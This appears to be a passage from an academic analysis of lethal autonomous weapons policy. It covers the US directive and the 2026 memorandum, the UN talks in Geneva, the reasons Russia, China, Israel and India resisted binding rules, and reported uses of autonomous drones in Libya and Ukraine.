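On June 5, 2026, Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. His order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Trump still required rigorous testing and held commanders responsible for lawful use. He also required AI to be controllable, meaning people can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. The memorandum does not include the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

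The deadline passed on September 3. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best evidence of American policy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, points out that the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision before. It proposes treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Yearly revision could thus extend the rules to software they don't now cover, but it also gives each administration a regular chance to relax them.

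Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) expected the rules to become looser. In a letter to defense secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, he warned that a rushed update could lead to civilian deaths and to American troops being killed by their own weapons. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. His objections were practical, and he did not argue in the letter that a machine should not decide to kill.

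The Pentagon was short of people to supervise its AI even before the order. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to congressional auditors cited in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### The American case against binding rules

American diplomats argue first that existing law is enough. International humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians, whatever technology an army uses, and each government can set its own controls to comply with it. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, summarized the usual reply for Reuters in a report carried by Al-Monitor (2026). The law places duties on states and individuals but not on machines, so others see a gap in accountability. If a weapon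 that passed every test kills the wrong people, the commander may have acted with proper care and the programmer may have intended no harm, in which case nobody has committed a crime.

The directive itself is a better reply, because the Pentagon wrote its 24 pages of requirements to cover what the law of war does not settle, including how far a machine may act alone and how much its operators must understand. Supporters of a treaty want some of the same requirements. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the draft in Geneva no longer required the effects of these weapons to be traceable and explainable to those responsible for using them. The Pentagon already requires technology that its personnel can audit and explain. An American official could answer that a government can adapt its own policy as the technology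 changes, whereas a treaty is hard to amend. Trump's order illustrates this flexibility, which is also why other governments do not want to rely on American policy.

A second argument is that autonomy can save civilians. *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a US paper of March 2018, argued that automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets can make strikes more accurate and reduce collateral damage. This is plausible, since a missile that corrects its course will hit fewer neighboring houses than one that doesn't. But most of that benefit comes from weapons that hit targets a person has already chosen. The Pentagon classes these weapons as semi-autonomous, and the drafts in Geneva would not have banned them. To justify autonomous weapons, the United States would have to show that machines also choose targets better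 than people do. If they eventually do, the objection based on civilian deaths fails and opponents will have to rely on arguments about human dignity.

American diplomats also used to argue that it was premature to negotiate rules for weapons nobody could define. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* supports this in part, finding that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the categories. Yet the Pentagon has worked with a definition since 2012, and by December 2025 the diplomats in Geneva had provisionally agreed on one much like it in their *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025). Disputes remain over borderline cases, as they do in most areas of law. The argument has become hard to defend since the United States accepted a description of the weapons in September 2026.

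The argument about rivals is the hardest to answer. American officials have said that the country may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, and in his memorandum Trump accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Violations of a treaty would be hard to prove, and an owner could change a drone's software the day after an inspection. A state that obeyed the treaty might therefore face an enemy that did not. Its disadvantage would be greatest when jamming cut the link between its weapons and their operators, because autonomy helps most then.

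Supporters of a treaty can reply that the United States accepted the ban on blinding lasers without any system of inspection, but those lasers had little military value, so the risk was small. A more convincing reply is that a treaty could require roughly what the Pentagon says it does anyway. If Russia or China then cheated, the United States would be no worse off than it is under its own directive, and it could accuse them of breaking a rule. This reply works for a requirement of human judgment but not for a ban on weapons that select people, because the directive does not rule out such weapons.

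### The declaration and the summits

The United States' alternative to a treaty is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department published in November 2023. It is not legally binding and does not prohibit any weapon. Governments that endorse it say they will review the legality of new military AI, have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, train the people who operate it, test it throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles the directive and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

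By November 27, 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, according to the Congressional Research Service, though Russia and China had not. This was rapid growth for a text issued a year earlier, whereas the CCW had needed ten years of talks to produce a draft. The declaration is broader than the proposed treaty, since it applies to all military AI, including programs that only recommend targets to an officer. But endorsing it requires very little of a government, and there is no procedure for complaining about a government that ignores its promises. The declaration also depended on American diplomats to promote it. When the Congressional Research Service updated its primer in March 2026, its latest count of endorsers was still from November 2024.

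A series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, promoted similar ideas. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China supported a general call to action. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China declined.

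The United States' refusal to endorse the declaration in Spain is harder to explain than its opposition to a treaty. The declaration was not binding, so concerns about verification or losing a useful weapon hardly applied. It contained the kind of voluntary principles that the United States had for years recommended instead of a treaty.

### The change in the American position

The United States has never supported negotiations on a treaty. It opposed them in 2018 and 2021, but usually presented itself as a constructive participant in the talks. It voted for the General Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024.

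The United States (2025) still used this language in a statement to the First Committee on October 23, 2025. It praised the expert group's "significant progress" and called the group "the best forum for multilateral work on LAWS". It also thanked Czechia for joining ten other states in endorsing the Draft Articles, which the United States and several allies had first presented in 2023. The articles derive prohibitions and precautions from existing humanitarian law. Two weeks after the statement, the United States voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons.

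A preference for Geneva over New York cannot fully explain that vote. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution, which set up separate talks in New York, while the 2025 resolution called on the CCW to finish its work. The 2025 text moved further from the American position by referring to future negotiations, which the United States had always resisted. But the American government had also changed, and the effects of the two changes cannot be separated from the votes alone. The refusal in Spain three months later suggests that the change of government mattered more, because no treaty was at issue there.

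By March 2026, Reuters was listing the United States and Russia as opponents of new binding rules. American diplomats kept that position at the November conference.

### Stigma or military caution

One reading of this history is that the stigma influenced the United States for about ten years. The Pentagon set written limits on itself, put three senior officials in charge of approvals, and defended autonomy on humanitarian grounds. When it revised the directive in 2023, Horowitz said that one aim was a common understanding of the policy "both inside and outside the Pentagon." A government worried about its reputation would behave this way. Officials have also avoided confirming whether the country is developing lethal autonomous weapons, though armies keep many things secret for other reasons.

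The dates don't fit this reading well. The Pentagon signed the directive on November 21, 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* and months before the Campaign's public launch. The Pentagon must have drafted most of the text before there was much of a movement to respond to, although individual scholars had been calling for a ban for years.

The directive's stated purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", the Federation of American Scientists reported when the directive appeared. The possible causes it listed included human error, coding errors and cyber attacks. The armed forces had reason to worry about such failures, because Patriot air defense batteries had shot down a British jet and an American one during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Even an officer with no moral concerns about killing by machine would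 want a weapon that attacks only what its commander intended.

If caution was the Pentagon's main motive, it should have become more willing to field autonomous weapons as they became more useful, and it did. In August 2023, seven months after she signed the revised directive, deputy secretary of defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, mainly to counter China. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) expected the program to force choices about which weapons were reliable enough to use. Replicator was announced under Joe Biden, so interest in such systems was not limited to Trump.

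Hegseth then made autonomy a central part of military planning. On September 30, 2026, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programs together under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, although it needs legislation from Congress. The command is meant to supply large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. Hegseth compared these drones to the English longbow at Agincourt. A government that felt a strong stigma against autonomous weapons would probably not have put "autonomous" in the command's name. But the command doesn't prove that the Pentagon has accepted autonomous killing,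 because a person may well choose the targets for most of these drones.

Overall, caution explains the US record better than stigma does. Stigma may explain some of the language, and perhaps the effort put into the Political Declaration, but the United States has not given up any autonomous weapon it clearly wanted. Its early restraint required little sacrifice, if the Pentagon was right that no weapon had needed senior review by 2019. The changes since 2025 also follow a wider loosening of weapons policy under Trump, including on landmines, and the memorandum of June 2026 came after a quarrel with an AI supplier over similar limits. Politics therefore probably affected the timing of the changes.

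Even Trump's memorandum defers somewhat to the norm, since it describes a lack of human oversight as a fault in America's competitors. In Adler-Nissen's terms, this is rejection of the stigma. The next version of the directive will be a better test than any of these statements. Weapons that select people are now closer to being useful than they were in 2012 or 2023. If the Pentagon keeps the senior review for them but drops it for weapons that attack only objects, military caution alone would not easily explain the difference.

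## Why Russia, China, Israel and India resisted binding rules

American officials who opposed a treaty could point to a US directive. Russia, China, Israel and India have published little that is comparable, so the papers they wrote for the UN are the best guide to their reasons. All four governments are reluctant to accept binding rules, but they disagree with one another more than that suggests.

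### Russia

Russia has been the most open opponent. At the expert group's first session in 2017, it announced that it would not adhere to any ban, moratorium or regulation on such weapons, according to OODA Loop's *Russia to the United Nations* (2017).

In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia argued that international humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons and needs no adapting. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Russia correctly pointed out that the protocol does not specify how to do this or oblige states to publish the results, and it saw no need for a common procedure. It also rejected the Campaign's appeal to the Martens Clause, arguing that humanity and public conscience cannot be the "absolute and sole" reason for restricting a weapon, though the Campaign has never relied on that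 clause alone.

Russia argues on humanitarian grounds that autonomous weapons aim better than people and make fewer mistakes. It listed the operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the sources of human error. Opponents of autonomous weapons consider a soldier's conscience a safeguard because, although it can make him hesitate, it can also make him refuse to fire on a crowd.

Russia called human control "an important constrainer" but defined it loosely. It said each state should choose its own methods, which could include reliable parts, realistic testing, trained staff, or limits on the targets, area and length of an attack. Under this definition, a commander who launches a well-tested, short-range drone controls it even if nobody is watching. Russia suggested that operators monitor the weapons continuously and be able to stop them, but said only that this "could be effective".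 It considered the phrase "meaningful human control" political and wanted to keep it out of the talks.

Russia also insists on the CCW and its consensus rule, which gives Russia a veto. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) said Russia voted against the General Assembly's 2024 resolution because the text was meant to undermine the CCW's expert group. Russia says this group can balance humanitarian concerns against defense interests.

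### China

On the surface, China's position is much closer to the Campaign's. On April 13, 2018, its delegation said it wanted to "negotiate and conclude" a protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), the delegation stressed that the ban would cover only their use, so states could still develop and stockpile them. Such a ban can matter, since the Geneva Protocol of 1925 also banned the use of gas but not its development or stockpiling.

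The greater difficulty is China's definition. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It named five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon and proposed a ban on weapons that have all five, which leaves out a lot. Suppose an army sends an explosive drone over a valley for two hours to look for people in enemy uniform. The drone attacks the first one it recognizes without asking anybody, though an operator can call it back by radio. The proposed ban would not cover this drone.

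| China's criterion | The drone | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| It is lethal | It carries an explosive charge | Yes |
| Humans do not intervene or exercise control at any point in the task | Nobody approves the target, but an operator can call the drone back | Arguable |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | The operator can | No |
| It kills regardless of conditions and targets | It looks for enemy uniforms | No |
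| It learns by itself and exceeds human expectations | Its software stays the same during the flight | No |

The drone fits the description diplomats accepted in September 2026, because it identifies, selects and attacks a person without human intervention. But it meets at most two of China's five criteria, and without the radio it would meet three, which is still too few for a ban. Under those criteria, a government could call for a ban on autonomous weapons and buy thousands of these drones without contradicting itself.

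On the day in 2018 that China announced its support for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, CNAS reports, its air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. A swarm that someone can recall falls outside China's later definition of these weapons, and a ban on use would not affect a contest anyway. China would prohibit weapons that nobody can stop and that attack regardless of target. Hardly any army would want such weapons, since they also endanger their owner.

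China does require that the weapons it considers acceptable always be under human control and that people be able to suspend them at any time. Strictly applied, this standard would rule out the drone whenever the enemy jams its radio. But China would leave the measures for this category to each country, so other governments could hardly hold China to the standard. A weapon that nobody can suspend but that does not learn would fall into neither category.

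A narrow ban could still prove useful later, as the 1899 ban on gas shells did. China cites the protocol on blinding lasers as a model. But governments might treat everything outside the ban as approved.

Russia's definition covers unmanned devices "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any operator involvement. The Harpy is a munition, so Russia could argue that the definition does not cover it.

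China long attached a condition to its support for a treaty. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Gerald Mako, Lieber Institute, 2026) quotes Chinese diplomats as backing a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", meaning after agreement on definitions and scope. China abstained again on the General Assembly's resolution in 2025, and its *Working paper* (2025), submitted the same month, still stressed consensus and "legitimate military security needs".

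By November 2026 China had apparently softened its resistance. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarizing a Guardian report, lists China among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one. Willingness is much weaker than support, and China risked little by expressing either while Russia was refusing to negotiate.

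### Israel and India

Israel makes the most careful legal argument of the four. In its 2024 submission, it distinguished the rules of humanitarian law from ideas such as control, predictability and reliability, which may help an army follow the rules but are not rules themselves. It wrote that no international law requires "human control" and that such control is not "an end in and of itself". This is accurate, but it is a poor argument against a treaty, because supporters want a treaty to create that requirement.

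Israel also objects, more persuasively, to judging a weapon by its capabilities without considering where and how an army will use it. A Harpy searching for radars could endanger many civilians over a city but few over open sea. The drafts in Geneva partly met this objection by limiting the targets, area and length of an attack instead of banning all autonomous weapons. Israel nonetheless opposed a timetable for a binding instrument in November 2026, according to another Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

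In *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a working paper for the expert group, India described technology as "value-neutral" and wrote that "the stigmatization of technology for fear of its misuse should be avoided". But the Campaign objects to letting a machine choose whom to kill, and has nothing against cameras or software. India came close to conceding this when it wrote that the legal and ethical questions come mainly from delegating life-and-death decisions to machines, and from what this means for human dignity.

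India used the dignity argument, which Rosert and Sauer had made for a broad rule, to justify a narrow one. It reasoned that if the problem is machines deciding to kill people, a framework should cover only weapons designed for use against people. Of these, India would prohibit only the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and such use is already illegal. It would exempt uncrewed vehicles and weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop. Read literally, the exemption for uncrewed vehicles could cover many armed drones.

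Israel and India both write about security in general terms. Israel mentions "military necessity" without describing any threat to itself, and India wants to balance military necessity with humanitarian considerations. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, published by MP-IDSA, a defense institute in New Delhi, is more direct and links India's preference for voluntary commitments to its "unique security considerations". In its working paper, India also asks that governments be held accountable for helping terrorists, a demand presumably aimed at Pakistan.

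### Britain and South Korea

Britain and South Korea resisted more quietly. On October 22, 2026, a group of 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict mandate to negotiate. Britain, which had previously argued that existing law was sufficient, did not join them. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Guardian's reporting, both countries preferred a non-binding agreement at the November conference. South Korea had also refused to support negotiations in 2018.

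The same account also lists France and Germany among those that resisted a binding law, although both had signed the Irish-led statement. They may have wanted negotiations but been willing to accept a weaker result, or the list may be too broad. Only Britain and South Korea had earlier acted in ways that support their inclusion.

### Explanations for the resistance

Governments rarely admit that they oppose a rule because they want the weapon it would restrict. There are six common explanations for the four states' resistance, and each can be tested against the record.

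The difficulty of defining autonomous weapons does not seem to have been Russia's main objection, because Russia still refused to negotiate two months after diplomats agreed on a description in September 2026. It had insisted in 2024 that a definition should not rest on functions alone, but it accepted this description, which was made up of functions (identifying, selecting and engaging a target). China had required agreement on a definition first, and its resistance apparently eased once there was one. The United States, which had used its own definition since 2012, remained opposed to binding rules.

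Fear that rivals would cheat was probably not the four governments' main reason for resisting binding rules. American officials worry about rivals, but none of the four governments raises verification in the papers described here. Russia opposes even a mandatory common procedure for reviewing weapons, and Mako notes that China reveals very little about its own reviews. Mako is right that outsiders could hardly check compliance, but governments that feared cheating above all would probably ask for inspections and more openness, or at least complain about it. Some may have the fear without saying so, because if they demanded inspections, they might have to accept inspectors too.

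A government that sincerely believed existing law was enough would be willing to write that law down and careful to obey it. Israel has argued its position consistently, and the United States proposed articles based on existing law. Russia fails both tests. In November it refused to negotiate even a protocol meant mainly to codify existing law. Løvold reports that it objected to negotiations of any kind, not just to the risk that codifying a rule might change its meaning. In Ukraine, Russian operators have deliberately attacked civilians with drones that they steer themselves, as Mako recounts in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). The American vote is also hard to explain by legal conviction, because it changed in 2025 although the law had not.

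The defense industry is another possible cause. If it were decisive, arms exporters would resist rules and importers would accept them. Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome in November to opposition from big arms-producing nations, and Israel, which has sold loitering munitions abroad, fits this pattern. But France, Germany and Italy also export many weapons, and all three signed the October call for a negotiating mandate. India, a very large importer, was reluctant. The industry's interests are also hard to separate from the army's, because a weapon sells when soldiers expect it to work.

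The desire to protect a lead in AI explains the United States' position fairly well but the other countries' positions badly. If it were the main motive, the countries ahead in AI would resist limits most and those behind would welcome them. But China, the closest rival to the United States in AI, was more open to a protocol, while Russia, well behind both, was the most obstructive. India more plausibly had the opposite motive. It insists that nobody restrict access to technology for peaceful purposes, which suggests it fears that rules written now would keep it behind.

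Expected military value explains more of the record than the other five explanations. If it drives policy, governments should resist rules on weapons they have or plan to build and accept rules on weapons they do not want. China's five criteria and India's exemption for weapons already in use both fit this pattern. The 28 states that supported a ban in April 2019 came mainly from the Global South, according to *Norm-making and the Global South* (Bode, 2019). After the November conference, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) likewise described the countries that have the technology as the reluctant ones. The US government also became more hostile to a treaty as the Pentagon invested more in autonomy.

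Military value does not explain everything, though. Ukraine has more immediate use for autonomous drones than almost any other country, and it abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution. Yet the Guardian's report lists it, along with China and Iran, among the states that supported or would accept a protocol in November 2026. Ukraine may have wanted to isolate Russia, or it may have expected a protocol to permit the drones it needs. Military value also can't explain why Russia was so much more obstructive than the United States. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates sought a text everyone could accept. Russia was also fighting the European Union over speaking rights at the same conference, so part of its obstruction probably had little to do with autonomous weapons.

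### Support for human control

All four governments have said that humans should have some role. China requires acceptable weapons to be "always under human control". India calls human judgement and oversight "essential", and in June 2026 it told a UN meeting that human accountability must remain central to military AI, NDTV reports. Russia accepts human control as a constraint but not as a common standard. Israel (2019) told the expert group that human judgment would "always be an integral part" of any process involving these weapons. The United States, whose directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control during the week of the November conference.

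None of these governments argues that machines should decide to kill without any human responsibility, although Russia's complaint about the operator's morals comes close. Their agreement on this point is evidence of a norm, at least about what governments may say in public. In Adler-Nissen's terms, most of them reject the stigma, meaning they accept that uncontrolled killing by machines would be wrong but deny that their own weapons would do it.

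Excuses of this kind are only weak evidence of stigma, because the promises require so little change. Commanders want weapons that obey them regardless of the Campaign, and nearly everything on Russia's list of control methods is ordinary military practice. The evidence would be stronger if a government gave up a useful weapon, or accepted a common standard it disliked, to appear to be in control. None of the four is known to have done so. Israel even told the UN in 2024 that the law does not require human control.

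India's warning may be better evidence that the Campaign has had some effect, since diplomats have little reason to argue against stigmatizing a technology unless they think others might succeed. But the warning is about a future stigma, and India evidently did not expect to lose standing by objecting in writing.

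## Autonomous weapons in Libya, Ukraine and later wars

For years diplomats and campaigners argued mostly about future weapons. Then in March 2021 a UN panel wrote that fighters in Libya had already used autonomous weapons, and reports from Ukraine followed. Use in war is a harder test of the stigma than a vote in Geneva, because a stigmatized weapon should embarrass its users and carry some penalty for its makers.

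### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish four-rotor drone that dives at its target and explodes. In spring 2020 Libya's UN-recognized government, with Turkish help, was driving eastern commander Khalifa Haftar's troops away from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the country's arms embargo, described the retreat in a few lines of a 548-page report. It wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

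Some news reports presented this as the first killing by an autonomous machine, but the panel had not said so. The panel wrote "or", so its account does not specify which weapon hit which target. Its remark about the data link describes how the weapons were programmed and does not confirm that any attack happened that way. An article in The Verge, which the ICRC reproduces in its legal casebook, applied the phrase "suffered significant casualties" to Haftar's forces, but the panel used it for their Pantsir air defense systems.

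According to *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), it was impossible to say whether the attack was autonomous. The Kargu drone would fit most definitions of an autonomous weapon if it could find targets and tell them apart, but it was closer to a heat-seeking missile if it only locked onto something in its camera's view.

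The panel's legal complaint was that Turkey had broken the arms embargo, and the panel listed the Kargu in the same table as Turkish howitzers and frigates. The table also includes a Harpy, which finds and attacks radars on its own and is a much clearer case of an autonomous weapon than the Kargu. Yet the public argument was about the Kargu, probably because it is designed to attack people.

Turkey and the manufacturer, STM, denied the story. According to Project Ploughshares' *Kargu-2 debate raises awareness of autonomous weapons*, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". That summer a Turkish delegate told an informal CCW meeting that the panel was wrong. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Ismail Demir, Turkey's head of defense procurement, also denied it but added that "technologically,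 we can put this capability on the field". An earlier head of STM had advertised the Kargu's facial recognition.

Denial is a sign of stigma, and Turkey could have boasted of a military first but chose not to. However, a company also has a commercial reason to assure armies that its weapon does only what they tell it to, so the denials are at best moderate evidence of stigma.

The report did not prompt other governments to act quickly. Dettmer (2021), in *Possible First Use of AI-Armed Drones Triggers Alarm Bells*, described a "frenetic debate" among Western security officials and analysts. World Politics Review's *The Campaign to Ban 'Killer Robots' Just Got a Boost* predicted that the event would spur efforts toward a treaty. Nine months later, the CCW's review conference again failed to agree on negotiations.

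### Drones in Ukraine

Drones now account for most of the killing in Ukraine. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defense minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95 per cent. That figure covers all kinds of drones, and no reliable public count exists of those that attack autonomously.

Both armies jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and the link often fails in the last stretch before the target. Engineers have therefore added software that tracks a target in the camera image once the pilot has selected it, so the drone can keep flying toward it after the signal is lost. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An increase that large gives an army a strong reason to ignore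 any stigma. In summer 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits of this type.

These drones are not autonomous weapons by the usual definition, because a person has chosen the target. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, though she thought it plausible that hundreds or thousands would be operating within a few years. The Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026) reported that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator.

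The clearest claim that someone has gone further comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian games entrepreneur who now makes drones. He told *New Scientist* in June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had run a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, sending ten quadcopters toward Russian positions in a "Terminator mode" to search an area and attack what they found. Nobody could see the drones' video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Pilots who flew over the area afterwards reported that the drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

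*Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by UNITED24 Media, an outlet with ties to the Ukrainian government, calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence to date of such killings. That evidence is thin because he sells drones, no operator watched the attack, and a later inspection cannot easily show which weapon did the damage. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) rightly added "if confirmed".

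How he told the story is better documented. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, he spoke at a Ukrainian embassy press event. He did not hide the test or apologize for it, and he had even given the drones' setting the name that opponents had used to ridicule the Campaign.

Russia is developing similar weapons. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on December 2, 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. These designs run on ordinary single-board computers, some of which cost about $100. She does not say that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets, and a drone can navigate by itself to a place that an officer selected beforehand.

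Ukrainian officials and their partners often speak of the new weapons with pride. Fedorov called for an "Army of Robots". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded a drone company that is active on the Ukrainian front. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that he considers the war one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history.

People also make excuses for using autonomous weapons. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". Those who appeal to necessity concede that there is something to excuse, as Iraq did when it claimed self-defense for its use of gas. The Ukrainian defense ministry's rules still prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. Ukraine also took part in the treaty talks and was reportedly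 willing to accept a protocol that could leave most of its present drones legal.

### Software that recommends targets

The war in Gaza drew attention to a different use of AI. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing six intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. Another program, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was only a database for comparing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

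Even if everything in the magazine's account is true, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it has no warhead and an officer approves the target before a pilot attacks it. Similar software has become common. Ukraine's forces use programs from the American company Palantir and their own Delta system, which combines reports and drone video into a shared picture of the battlefield.

News reports often mix autonomous weapons with other drones. Deen opens his account of the November 2026 conference with the spread of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. He then describes deadly drone attacks in Sudan but does not indicate that those drones chose their own targets.

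Diplomats have defined autonomous weapons more carefully. Near the end of the expert group's last session, its chair said the agreed description applies to weapons based on what they can do, whatever their designers intended, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. It covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a general category, such as any tank in a valley, but not one that attacks a specific group that people have identified, such as a particular formation.

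| System | Who chooses the target | Does the description cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot | No |
| Drone that finishes an attack after losing its link | The pilot, before the link fails | No, unless it can also choose targets itself |
| Drone in "Terminator mode" | Software, within an area that people set | Yes |
| Targeting software such as Lavender | An officer, on the software's advice | No |

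Under this reading, the Kargu's mode when it attacked in Libya would not have mattered, but someone would still have had to prove what its software could do.

Attention to targeting software helped the Campaign by showing that human approval can be almost meaningless. Hoskins calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. That is too sweeping, since an officer with an hour and independent intelligence can overrule a program, but it fits the account of approvals taking 20 seconds per name. The example of targeting software also supports Rosert and Sauer's advice to demand meaningful control over every attack instead of banning a category of weapons.

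But the same attention made it less clear what was being stigmatized. The Campaign acknowledged that Lavender was not an autonomous weapon but warned that people trust such systems too readily. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a separate resolution on military AI in general. If the most alarming uses of AI in war leave a human formally in charge, a treaty on autonomous weapons will not cover them.

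### How practice sets the standard

Bode and Huelss argued in 2018 that armies would settle what counts as acceptable before diplomats did. They distinguished fundamental norms about right and wrong, which people debate in public, from procedural norms about what works, which an organization develops for itself.

They argue that needing a person to approve an attack slows the weapon down, and that the enemy can jam the link to that person, so officers have a practical reason to hand one more step to the software. If it goes well, this becomes normal practice, and rival armies copy it to keep up. Few outsiders object, because few know about it, and those who do know may accept it if it protects the army's own soldiers. In their view, what armies already do then defines "meaningful human control", so each accepted use lowers the amount of control that people expect.

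The Kargu's later history fits this argument. In 2021 Güleryüz said that an operator had to push a button before the drone could attack. In a January 2026 test, twenty Kargus divided themselves among three targets and attacked together on one operator's command, according to Army Recognition's *STM executes Türkiye's first live-fire drone swarm using 20 KARGU loitering munitions*. In May, twenty Kargus detonated anti-personnel warheads at a Turkish military exercise that included personnel from 50 countries. This time Güleryüz called the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" a "source of pride" (STM press release, 2026).

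Some of this is advertising, because a swarm that waits for a command is not fully autonomous. Destroying targets on a range is different from killing people. But within five years the same executive went from denying that his drone attacked autonomously to boasting that it did. Turkey's diplomats moved in the same direction. In the expert group's last session, they said for the record that the text's references to human control should not require "constant direct human control", and that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

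Other evidence fits less well. The description that diplomats accepted in 2026 exempts weapons whose targets people have chosen. The Pentagon's directive made much the same distinction in 2012, so the exemption may not be a concession to practice in Ukraine, though it looks like one. Practice can also strengthen control. Bode and Huelss themselves note that armies dislike giving up control and that the US military has cancelled several autonomous weapons programs after spending heavily on them. Ukraine's rule on verifying targets is also procedural, and it has remained in place through more than four years of war, even though breaking it would sometimes help.

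*Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (Bode and Huelss, 2022) adds submarines to the familiar cases of gas, nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. Governments restricted submarines only after navies had used them, and a 1936 agreement protecting merchant crews collapsed in the Second World War. Gas, however, became taboo after armies had used it. Early use therefore makes a norm harder to establish, but not impossible.

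### Victims as evidence

Campaigners have drawn a more hopeful conclusion from the same history. A post on Duck of Minerva pointed out that they could now use Libya as a practical demonstration that the future had arrived. Stop Killer Robots did so at once in *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, stating as fact that autonomous weapons had been used there, which was more than the panel's evidence supported. Five years later, in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, Gordon (2026) called for limits on the grounds that AI-guided drones were being tested in real wars.

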